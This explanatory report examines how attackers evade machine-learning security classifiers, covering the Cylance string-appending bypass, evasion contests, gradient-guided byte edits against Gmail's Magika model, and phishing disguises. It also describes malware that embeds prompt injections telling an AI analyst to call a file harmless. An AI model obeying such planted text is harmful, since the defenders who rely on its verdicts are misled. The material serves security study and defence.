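According to Skylight Cyber, the strings worked by changing the main model's score, and the exception list only showed the researchers where to look. Some retellings, including the one by Raff and colleagues, instead give the impression that the malware passed because it matched the exception list.

The correction for false alarms may have caused the bias, but this is less certain. Ashkenazy told Vice that the model was biased towards games because Cylance had been getting false alarms about them, but neither he nor Zini saw how Cylance trained the model. In September 2019 they revealed that the game was Rocket League and that many others worked just as well, including Fortnite, so an exception for one game can't be the whole explanation. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, gave Vice a more general explanation, that a model trained on harmless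 files learns their attributes and may give those attributes too much weight. The two explanations may both be right, since a company that wants fewer false alarms about games has good reason to train its model on more games.

### Why one addition worked on hundreds of files

Windows loads the parts of a program that its header describes and normally ignores anything after them. Text added there never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but the parser still reads the text, which changes the features. This gap between problem space and feature space lets the attacker change the features without touching the code.

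The same addition also works on many files, because its effect depends mostly on the added strings and only partly on the program they are appended to. As a simplified model, suppose the classifier adds up the evidence in a file, with negative numbers for signs of malware, and reports 1,000 × tanh(*s*), where *s* is the sum. Suppose also that the game's strings always add 4 to *s*.

| File | Sum and score before | Strings added once | Strings added twice |
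|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | −1.3, score −862 | 2.7, score 991 | 6.7, score 1,000 |
| Program B | −3, score −995 | 1, score 762 | 5, score 1,000 |
| Program C | −5, score −1,000 | −1, score −762 | 3, score 995 |

The attacker can get programs A and B past the detector without knowing anything about them, and can deal with program C by adding the strings again. In the real network, the intermediate layers make the effect vary from file to file, but the results followed the same pattern. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. Some other files scored higher than before but were still classified as malicious, and adding the strings repeatedly raised scores further.

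In the attack Lowd and Meek described, spammers could likewise reuse one list of innocent words for every message. Raff and colleagues call the Cylance bypass a rediscovery of that attack, and note that researchers had already published several possible defences.

### The test and the vendor's reply

Ashkenazy and Zini first tried the strings on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and report success with all ten. They then downloaded 384 other malicious files from online repositories. According to Vice, adding the strings raised these files' average score from −920 to 630, and about 84% of them passed. When the researchers added the strings several times, the average rose to 750 and 340 files (88.54%) passed.

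An antivirus product may block a program for what it does once it starts, as well as for a low static score. The researchers therefore ran altered malware on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT installed, and the product did not stop it. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules but that the model took precedence.

Ashkenazy did not warn Cylance before he went to the press, so the company learned of the bypass on 18 July 2019, the day it became public. Three days later BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was "universal" and described it as a way around one component in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of 50% in the company's internal tests, against about 85% in the researchers' tests. The difference matters little to an attacker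 who owns a copy of the product, who can test every altered file in advance and send only those that pass.

BlackBerry Cylance added controls to the parser that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also strengthened the model to detect when certain features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The parser controls address the cause most directly, because text that a program never uses is weak evidence of what the program does. Removing features also removes information that helped the model tell malware from legitimate software.

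The company then commissioned SE Labs, a product-testing firm, to check the repair. SE Labs altered common malware with the researchers' technique and some others, and the updated product detected every variation, according to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The announcement gives no sample size. Skylight Cyber reported on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV, and that it had been unable to check the edition for companies.

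The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the patch to stop the game's strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but not to solve the problem permanently. Researchers had fooled neural networks of similar structure in tasks such as face recognition, and the center inferred that the features left in Cylance's model "almost certainly" gave attackers enough freedom to fool it too. But it said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such manipulation harder. The center published its note on 1 August 2019, and a public contest began to provide such evidence that month.

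### The evasion competitions

The security company Endgame and the antivirus tester MRG Effitas opened the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition in August 2019. According to Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received fifty malicious programs and the full code and parameters of three open-source classifiers. They earned a point for each classifier that an altered program got past, up to 150 points, provided the program still worked. The organisers checked this by running every altered program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what programs do, and comparing its behaviour with the original's.

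| Year | Classifiers | Contestants registered | Best result against malware classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Three, all open to contestants | About 70 | All 150 points |
| 2020 | Three, two of them undisclosed | About 60 | The maximum score |
| 2021 | Six, built by contestants | More than 120, including a phishing track | 196 of 300 possible evasions |

CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack* reports that William Fleshman won a 2019 machine learning evasion contest by appending plain text to malware or inserting it into the files. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that only 11 contestants got past even one model, and that adding sections broke some of the malware.

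Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, also evaded the classifiers in all 150 tests, and they measured the effects of different changes to the files. MalConv and a variant of it read a file's raw bytes. The third classifier, LightGBM, used decision trees on features such as the header, imports and strings, which makes its input more like that of Cylance's model. Appending random data fooled the byte-reading classifiers, especially the original MalConv, but had the least effect on LightGBM. Appending strings from legitimate programs significantly affected all three once there were more than 10,000 strings. Copying header values from legitimate programs got only six files past all three classifiers.

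The MalConv variant was designed to prevent innocent material added to malware from disguising it. It had no negative weights, so signs of harmlessness were not meant to lower a file's malware score. It was also nearly useless as a product. When Ceschin and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 448 programs in a fresh Windows installation, the variant flagged 88% of them as malware, the original MalConv flagged 71%, and LightGBM flagged none.

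In 2020 the organisers kept two of the three models secret and let contestants submit defences. Only five contestants got working malware past at least one model, but Ceschin and Botacin reached the maximum score. The winning defence came from the Technical University of Braunschweig. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes it as a combination of several classifiers, measures to close the gap between a file and its features, and a stateful defence. The stateful defence takes earlier submissions into account, so it may detect an attacker who sends many slightly different versions of one file.

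The defences seemed much stronger a year later. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that nobody achieved a perfect score against the malware classifiers, and that the best classifiers missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them. But this percentage counts every failed attempt, and intruders can keep trying until something works. The winning team needed 600 queries for its 196 evasions, or about three for each.

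Kaspersky entered a team that year and first tried something close to the Cylance attack. The team trained its own model, calculated which features to change, and added bytes or sections to the malware to produce those features. The altered files did well against the team's own models, including ones of a different design, but five of the six contest models still detected them. At least one contest model discarded a file's last sections before scoring it, so material added there had no effect. The team then made riskier changes to headers and import tables, which would have earned about 180 points if every file had still worked. Many of the files did not behave correctly in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth. It concluded that simple manual changes had beaten the more sophisticated algorithms.

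The team also tested the contest models on legitimate programs such as Notepad, Paint and 7-Zip. The model that won the defenders' prize flagged most of them as malware. The rules allowed false alarms on less than 1% of a hidden set of files, but the team suspected that this set was too similar to the contestants' training data. If so, the winning model succeeded partly by flagging almost anything unfamiliar. A commercial vendor can't do that, because customers will complain when legitimate programs are blocked, and the vendor will have to make the model more lenient or add exceptions, as Cylance had done.

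Raff and colleagues offer a rough way to decide how much accuracy a defender should give up for robustness. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model. If all errors cost the same, the switch pays when

*z* < *A* × *p*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and it leaves out the cost of training. An error that admits an intruder can also do far more harm than a false alarm, which would justify a larger loss. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but they consider robustness one of the few workable remedies in the Cylance case, because the vendor has to give its model to potential attackers.

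### Commercial products since then

Evading a single classifier is easier than evading a whole product. MRG Effitas found that signature scanners detected most of the 2019 files with appended data, because the files still contained the original malware. Adding whole sections from legitimate programs worked better and also evaded some commercial machine-learning engines.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* measured the effect on real products with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. On average, 79% of the engines detected each of ten original malware files from the contest. Detection fell to 62% for the winning team's versions and to 65% for versions with sections of meaningless data added. It fell furthest, to 53%, when the organisers packed the malware into a self-extracting archive with ordinary compression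 software. Raff and colleagues also argue that malware authors have little need for adversarial machine learning while packing, which hides a program's contents until it runs, is cheap and easy to buy.

Ten files are a small sample, and VirusTotal doesn't show whether a product would have stopped the malware after it started. The figures are still the most useful measurement here of how commercial engines as a group respond to such changes, but they date from 2020 and are a poor guide to the evasion rate in 2026. Companies now commonly use endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which scan files and monitor what programs do on each computer. An intruder facing one has to get past the static model and then avoid suspicious behaviour.

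Studying such a product has become easier to automate. Ashkenazy and Zini read Cylance's code themselves, but in June 2026 SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* described giving similar work to a language model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. SpecterOps, a company that tests clients' defences by simulating attacks, put a copy of the endpoint product Cortex in the model's workspace and told it to work out which detections, rules and models the product contained and how it loaded them. A script restarted the model repeatedly, and a shared folder of notes let each round build on the last. This is evidence about the effort the analysis takes, but it doesn't establish how often malware based on the results would evade detection. Still, hiding a model's workings inside a shipped product offers less protection if software can do much of the reverse engineering.

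### Malware with messages for an AI analyst

Some security teams now use language models to examine suspicious files and explain what they do. Such a model may read the same strings that Cylance's engine looked up in its table. A malware author can therefore add a prompt injection, such as a sentence telling the model to report the file as harmless. Like the game's text, the injection never runs and can be reused in any number of files.

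The prompt injection in the Skynet malware of 2025 failed on the models that Check Point tried. One message tried on a few models is much weaker evidence than Skylight Cyber's test on 384 files. A comparable test would give an AI analyst several hundred known malicious files, with and without the added text, and count how many verdicts changed. It would also have to use the complete analysis system, because the same model may respond differently when other software has first extracted the strings or summarised the code.

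An instruction telling an AI analyst to ignore malware is also more suspicious than strings from Rocket League, which look innocent. Legitimate programs rarely contain such instructions, so a simple rule could search for them and treat them as evidence against the file. Malware authors could reword the instructions to avoid the rule, as spammers did with their advertisements.

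## The file-type model in Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail's malware scanner contains a model called Magika, which identifies an attachment's file type, such as a PDF or a Windows program. Unlike Cylance's model, Magika doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Gmail uses the file type to choose a scanner for the attachment. If Magika gets the type wrong, Gmail may send malware to a scanner that can't recognise it.

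In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues deliberately caused such errors and got a malicious PDF through Gmail. They then designed a defence, which Google deployed. All ten authors did the work at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had also co-written the original Magika paper.

### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures of known malware. If it finds no match, it identifies the file's type, using Magika alongside older tools, and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. The specialised scanners can find malware that signatures miss, but running all of them on every file would take too much computing power. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, according to *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024).

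Gmail can't rely on a file's name to identify its type, because the sender can change it. Older tools look for hand-written patterns, which trivial changes can defeat. In an example from Fratantonio and colleagues, a common tool recognises a line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign. Google's model, Magika, instead learned from 24 million files to distinguish 113 types. It scored 99% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels, while the best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported. *Magika* (2024) reports that the model let Google send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents. The model therefore probably helped Gmail catch more ordinary malware, but it also gave attackers a new target.

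To work quickly on files of any size, Magika reads only 512 bytes from the start of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end. A neural network uses these 1,536 bytes to estimate the probability of each file type. Magika then reports the most probable type that passes a confidence threshold, or a generic label if none does.

This makes Magika much easier to fool than a specialised scanner. An attacker can change a few unimportant bytes in the three places Magika reads and leave the malicious code alone. Getting past the PDF scanner requires hiding what the malware does while keeping it working. Google had also published the model, and its designers had not trained it to resist attack. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that someone might make small changes to a file so that Magika would misidentify it.

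An extra security check usually helps, because an intruder has to get past it as well as all the others. A model that chooses between checks is different, since its mistakes can remove the check that matters. Suppose that Gmail identifies the type of a malicious file correctly with probability *r*, that the right scanner catches such files with probability *d*, and that a wrong scanner catches them with probability *w*. If no signature matches, the probability that Gmail catches the file is

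*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *w*

Nasr and colleagues don't give the real detection rates, but suppose the right scanner catches 95% of these files and a wrong one catches 10%. If Gmail identifies the type of 99% of the files correctly, it catches about 94% of them. If an attacker reduces correct identification to 10%, Gmail catches only 18.5%, although every scanner works as well as before. Improving the right scanner from 95% to 99% would then raise the total to just 18.9%, because few of the files reach it.

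### Searching for the bytes to change

When the researchers began, Gmail was using Magika with the same parameters as Google's open-source release. They confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail, which treated them as the public version would. The attack was therefore white-box, since anyone could download Magika, compute its gradients and prepare a file without sending Gmail any test messages.

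Even with a copy of the model, an attacker can't try every possible change. Each of the 1,536 bytes can take 255 other values, which gives 391,680 ways to change one byte and about 8 × 10²⁵ ways to change five. Nasr and colleagues narrowed the search with greedy coordinate gradient, a method that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced for finding strings of text that jailbreak chat models. The search works in much the same way on Magika, though Magika reads bytes rather than tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

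The attacker first defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired wrong answer. The attacker then uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible substitution would lower it. These estimates are unreliable, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and a byte or token can't change by a very small amount. The attacker therefore uses them only to list promising substitutions, picks a batch from the list at random, runs the model on each resulting input, and keeps the substitution that lowers the loss most. The attacker then repeats the process from the altered input.

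For example, the gradient might predict that three substitutions will lower Magika's confidence that a file is a PDF by 9, 7 and 6 percentage points. When the attacker tries each one, the actual reductions are 2, 5 and 1. The attacker keeps the second substitution, even though the first had a larger predicted reduction, and then computes new gradients.

The method is "greedy" because it takes the best step available each time without planning ahead. It builds on AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tried replacements at only one chosen position in the text. Zou and colleagues found that considering all positions at each step worked much better for the same number of trials.

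The original search added text to the end of a request, and Nasr and colleagues adapted it to change bytes inside a file. Testing more candidates at each step helped, up to about 8,000. The researchers acknowledge the common objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, and suggest that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search with randomly chosen candidates.

### Fooling Magika and getting a file through Gmail

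The researchers first measured how easily they could fool Magika if the altered files didn't have to open. In a test on 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes was enough to make the model misidentify about 90% of them. Many of these changes would have been useless to an intruder because they would have broken the file. A PDF, for example, normally has to begin with a marker that identifies it as a PDF, and other formats store lengths or checksums that have to match the rest of the file.

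In the second experiment, the researchers changed only bytes that a program ignores or only displays, such as comments in JavaScript code, names of files inside a ZIP archive and text descriptions in an image. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start, although an attacker may first have to rearrange the file to make space. The researchers tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, and changing more bytes did so every time. The figure of 13 appears to count only the bytes that the search altered, not any earlier rearrangement of the file. Office documents needed the most changes.

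Nasr and colleagues describe this as changing 13 bytes of a malware sample, but the test files were probably almost all harmless. They came from Magika's own test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any file from VirusTotal that an antivirus engine flagged as malicious. If the researchers used the same ten files per format, the result for the seven formats is based on 70 files, not the full 1,130. Harmless files are suitable for testing whether Magika can distinguish a PDF from a ZIP archive, but the 90% rate at which it misidentified files doesn't measure how often malware would get through Gmail.

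The researchers give one example of a malicious file getting past Gmail's scanner. They took a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would be unlikely to stop it. They changed bytes to mislead Magika and made further changes to mislead the older file-type tools. They also removed ".pdf" from the end of the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika reported. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled.

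The proof of concept shows that the whole pipeline could fail, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate. It also doesn't show how much Magika contributed to the failure. Nasr and colleagues don't report a test of the same PDF with its name shortened and the older tools misled, but without the changes aimed at Magika. Their explanation that Gmail chose the wrong scanner is plausible, particularly since several of them knew the system from the inside, but an outsider can't check it from the published evidence.

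Removing the file extension can also hinder the attacker, because the recipient's computer may not recognise the file type and open the attachment. The altered PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that recognises files by their contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename the file.

### Defences that attackers could copy

The simplest fix was for Gmail to stop using the public parameters. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the private model differ from the public one. They assumed the attacker knew Magika's design and training code, could collect similar training data, and could train substitute models for a transfer attack.

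| Defence | Result against transfer attacks | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same design again from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute; close to a direct attack with many substitutes | Little or none |
| Use a different network design | Lower success, which rises again with a varied set of substitutes | Little or none |
| Read the three groups of bytes from slightly different, secret places | Over 90% success with enough substitutes | Little or none |
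| Adversarial training | Attacks succeed once they change more bytes than the training allowed for | Falls from 99% to 97% when training covers 10 bytes, and below 90% for 15 |
| Similarity unpairing | Lower success, which rises again with more substitutes | No significant loss |

Retraining helps because the new model makes somewhat different mistakes. An attacker can train several substitutes and look for a change that fools all of them, since such a change is more likely to exploit a mistake that Gmail's private model shares. Each extra substitute takes more computing time, so these defences make attacks harder, but they mainly stop attackers who lack the computing power to train enough substitutes.

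An attacker could also work out roughly the secret positions of the bytes Gmail was reading by sending it specially prepared files and seeing how it treated them. This adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, reduced the number of substitute models the attacker had to train.

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) introduced similarity unpairing, a defence for companies that run a large model on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. Across 19 networks, an attacker with the small version could make the large one up to 100 times more vulnerable, and the risk grew with the similarity between the two. Similarity unpairing trains the published model to stay accurate while making its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. In the Magika experiments, attackers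 who knew about the defence could train their own models in the same way and regain much of their lost effectiveness.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, was the only one of these defences that substantially reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, and even a one-point drop would mean a billion more errors for every 100 billion files that Gmail scans.

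### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. It is based on AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's 1,536 input bytes make 96 blocks. AES repeats a series of substitutions and rearrangements, and each repetition is called a round.

Google trains the private model on bytes scrambled with a particular key, so the model learns what a PDF looks like after that scrambling. An attacker can train a substitute model with a different key, but the same edit to a file will then produce different scrambled bytes for the two models. An edit that moves the substitute towards the wrong answer may therefore fail to mislead Gmail's model.

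Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs to identify a file. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes of its block after one full round and all 16 after two. Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round. They also scramble each block separately, so identical blocks still match each other afterwards, and the model can learn a consistent pattern from a typical PDF opening. They tried linking the blocks together, as some forms of encryption do, but this reduced accuracy too much.

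Only the key and the private model's parameters need to stay secret, and the researchers released the code for the defence. This follows ordinary practice in cryptography, where a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows how it works. A key is much harder to guess than a few reading positions, since AES keys have at least 2¹²⁸ possible values. If the key leaked, Google would have to choose a new key and train a new model, because the old model works only on bytes scrambled with the old key.

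According to Nasr and colleagues, one round has little effect on ordinary accuracy, but additional rounds reduce it significantly. They show the loss in a graph but don't give a number, so the defence is hard to compare with the two-point loss from adversarial training. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models, trained with different keys and random starts, and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Changing 50 bytes fooled the protected model only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have depended on the substitutes, because changing many bytes at random also made the model err.

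The cipher accounts for only part of the improvement from 90% success with 13 bytes to 20% with 50. The first figure is for an attacker who has Gmail's exact model, and the second is for one who doesn't. Retraining the model without any scrambling had already reduced success to 35% with 10 bytes, at least against an attacker with only one substitute. The cipher mainly prevents attackers from restoring the attack by training hundreds of substitutes.

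Nasr and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains "no advantage" from the public model if the private one has a defence like theirs. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the transfer attacks they tried gained little. They acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and the private parameters, or by testing enough files on the deployed system. Anyone can run such tests by opening a Gmail account and sending attachments to it, like the spammer in Lowd and Meek's study who had a mailbox behind the filter. The testing would be slow because Gmail doesn't tell the sender what type it has assigned to a file, and Google could look for accounts that send many slightly different versions of the same file.

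### Why 50 bytes is a small obstacle

Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes throughout the study, but they doubt that the count matters much for malware, because nobody checks a program for visible changes as they might a photograph. For example, a web page looks the same to a visitor whether a hidden comment in it is long or short.

The researchers keep the measure because it lets them compare defences on the same files, and because a model that fails after a few changes is fragile. But the measure is a poor estimate of an attacker's effort, because once the attacker has written software to make the changes, altering 50 bytes takes hardly any more work than altering 13. Most of the work is learning the file format and training substitute models. Since many formats have more than 1,000 bytes that an attacker can alter safely, the 20% success rate at 50 bytes isn't an upper limit on what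 a determined attacker could achieve.

Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the easiest part of Gmail's scanner to attack, which is a more modest goal than making it impossible to fool. The results suggest that they made progress, but whether they reached the goal depends on how hard the specialised scanners are to fool, which they didn't measure.

### Publishing a model that protects real users

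The open-source release made the attack easier, but it also let researchers find the problem. Magika's developers had invited people to send them adversarial examples, and Nasr and colleagues present their study as a response. They favour publishing a model but deploying a private version with its own secret. They published the defence, but they share the attack code only with universities that ask for it, in case criminals use it.

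Under this arrangement, outsiders can no longer download the model that protects Gmail and test it, so they have to rely on Google's account of how well the private version resists attack. Also, only companies that run their models on their own servers can keep them secret. Cylance put its model on customers' computers, where Ashkenazy and Zini could study it, and a secret key shipped with the product would have been exposed to the same analysis.

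The researchers had Gmail's permission, sent malware only to their own accounts, and worked with Google's engineers to fix the problem before they published. They say none of their attacks still work against Gmail. The study is strong evidence that a production system had this weakness, but it contains no evidence that criminals ever exploited it. A criminal who had exploited it might have left little trace, since Gmail would have recorded an ordinary attachment of the wrong type.

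Other organisations still use the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) reports over a million downloads a month and support for more than 200 file types, but does not discuss resistance to attack. The project's page, *Magika*, lists VirusTotal and the malware-tracking service abuse.ch among its users. A company that uses the published parameters to decide which attachments to examine more closely is about as exposed as Gmail was before the fix, although the newer model may not fail on the same files. The company could train a private version with the published defence, but would have to collect its own training data because Google can't share the files it used.

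## Phishing pages that got past commercial detectors

An email without an attachment can still start an intrusion by linking to a phishing page, which copies a trusted website and sends whatever the visitor types to the attacker. The attacker may then use a stolen password for initial access. Security companies use machine-learning models to find such pages. Some research on these models uses pages that criminals made, whereas the Cylance and Gmail studies used files that the researchers had altered themselves.

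### How a detector judges a page

The simplest defence is a list of known phishing addresses, but new pages aren't on it yet. Detectors therefore also examine a page's address, code and appearance. An address may be suspiciously long, or imitate a brand with one character changed, as in "paypa1" with a digit at the end. The page's HTML may contain unusual links to other websites. Yuan, Rado and colleagues explain in *I can't recognize (yet)* (2026) that some of these detectors also have to query outside services, such as domain registration records, which makes them costly to run.

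A detector that judges appearance looks for a contradiction, such as a page that resembles PayPal's at an address that PayPal doesn't own. It usually takes a screenshot, finds the logo, and uses a neural network to turn the logo into a list of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for the logos of protected brands, and applies a rule:

phishing if similarity(page's logo, brand's logo) ≥ *t* and the address does not belong to the brand

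Suppose the threshold *t* is 0.85, and the logo on a fake PayPal page has a similarity of 0.93 to the real one. The detector recognises the brand, finds that the address isn't PayPal's and reports the page. If the attacker blurs the logo and the similarity falls to 0.80, a visitor may still recognise the logo, but the detector finds no match. It then treats the page as harmless, because it would otherwise raise false alarms about every legitimate website whose brand isn't on its list.

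### The case that attackers guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers mostly get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics found through guesswork and experience. Academic research focuses on more sophisticated attacks, often computed from a model's gradients. Companies rarely see evidence of such attacks and give defences against them low priority. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues traced the idea to a seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

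A review covered 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% ran experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Neural networks were the only models studied in 89%, although companies also use simpler models such as decision trees, some of which have no gradients to compute. About 20% tested a system in real use. Three papers gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

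Most of the papers also attacked a model on its own, although a deployed model is usually part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence, which one co-author knew from working at its parent company Meta, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. Only the fourth judges the content of a post, which is where the neural networks that researchers like to attack are most useful. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it. An attack that needs thousands of test posts would probably fail at the first layer, even if it worked well against the content model.

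### One hundred pages from a commercial detector

The survey and the Facebook example make the thesis plausible but don't show what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector combines several image classifiers. The detector gives each page a confidence score, and company analysts check the pages it can't classify with confidence.

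The study covered the 40 websites that phishing campaigns imitated most in July 2022. That month the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the authors went through the screenshots and asked of each whether it could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 screenshots. The pages they discarded were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo. The two worked independently and met regularly to settle disagreements. They labelled the 100 pages as follows:

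| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so pages often combined tactics. Many of the tactics interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. Others, such as leaving out the logo, take no skill. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the pages bore little resemblance to gradient-based adversarial examples, but said they couldn't rule out that some attackers had used gradients.

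The sampling method in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes gradient-based attacks harder to find. The sample came from pages that the detector was uncertain about and that therefore went to analysts. Gradient-based attacks aim to make the detector confident that a page is harmless, which would have kept the page from the analysts, so these attacks may be rarer among the uncertain pages than among all the pages that got through. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, and many adversarial examples contain changes too small for a person to see. The paper's website has screenshots of all 100 pages, which let others check the labels but reveal little about how the attackers made the pages.

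The sample is better evidence about the tactics it does contain. It shows that criminals were using crude changes on live pages in 2022 and that these changes confused a commercial detector. However, the study doesn't report how many of the 100 pages reached a victim, so it doesn't show how well each tactic worked.

### What a disguise costs

Apruzzese and colleagues explain attackers' choices by their cost. A criminal who can get enough pages through by blurring a logo has no reason to pay for a better method. A rough model of a phishing campaign is

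profit = *N* × *p* × *q* × *v* − *c*

where *N* is the number of people who receive the link, *p* the probability that the page gets past the detector, *q* the share of recipients who then enter a password, *v* the value of a password and *c* the cost of the disguise. Suppose that 10,000 people receive the link and each password is worth $5. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Page | *p* | *q* | Income | Cost | Profit |
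|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | 5% | 2% | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Blurred logo | 40% | 1.5% | $300 | $20 | $280 |
| Logo optimised by an algorithm | 90% | 2% | $900 | $2,000 | −$1,100 |
| The same, with the cost spread over ten campaigns | 90% | 2% | $900 | $200 | $700 |

The optimised logo gets the most passwords but loses money if the attacker uses the method only once. It becomes the best choice if the attacker can reuse it, buy it from someone who sells to many criminals, or download it free. The cost argument therefore depends on how long a method keeps working.

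In a public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common feature. Attackers need that variety because a company that spots a common feature can block all the attacks. Battista Biggio, a researcher in adversarial machine learning, replied that his work was meant to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, are much less secure and need improvement. He said it had never aimed to bypass a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were talking about different attackers, since companies worry most about large-scale attacks, while researchers often imagine subtle ones.

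Someone breaking into a particular company may be closer to the attacker researchers assume, because a few stolen passwords can be enough. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every automated check before employees reported them, collected from five companies over ten months. Most belonged to small, infrequent campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. An attacker running a small campaign gains less from reusing a method but can put more effort into each victim, and keeping the campaign small is itself an easy way to avoid detection.

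In the phishing track of the 2021 evasion competition, contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors gave the pages low scores while they still looked the same in a browser. Contestants could see the scores but not the models. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the number of queries they used is a rough measure of the work involved. The winners, two people from Kaspersky, used 320 queries, the third-placed contestant used 608, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982.

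The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but finished on day 42, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase in time, although two people for 42 days is seven times one person for 12 days. Both figures count calendar days, not hours of work, and the winners made their first submission only on day 31. The fourth team probably automated its attack and may have needed the least human effort. A criminal who can send unlimited queries might prefer that approach, but one who faces Facebook's first layer could not use it.

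### Later tests of detectors that compare logos

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied criminals' pages on a much larger scale. They collected 451,514 phishing pages that had been online between July 2021 and July 2023 and imitated 270 brands. They retrained seven detection models from published research, none of them commercial products, and ran them on the whole collection, except for the most computationally demanding model, which they ran on a sample. They examined 6,000 failures by hand.

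The missed pages included some without logos or login forms and some with logos in altered colours. One page showed "facebook" in capital letters and a different font. These features match tactics in the 2022 sample, but a missed page doesn't prove that the attacker meant to fool a model. A phisher may leave out a logo through carelessness, and a detector may miss a page because its reference list contains a brand's old logo. The collection came from reported phishing addresses, so it leaves out pages that nobody recognised as phishing.

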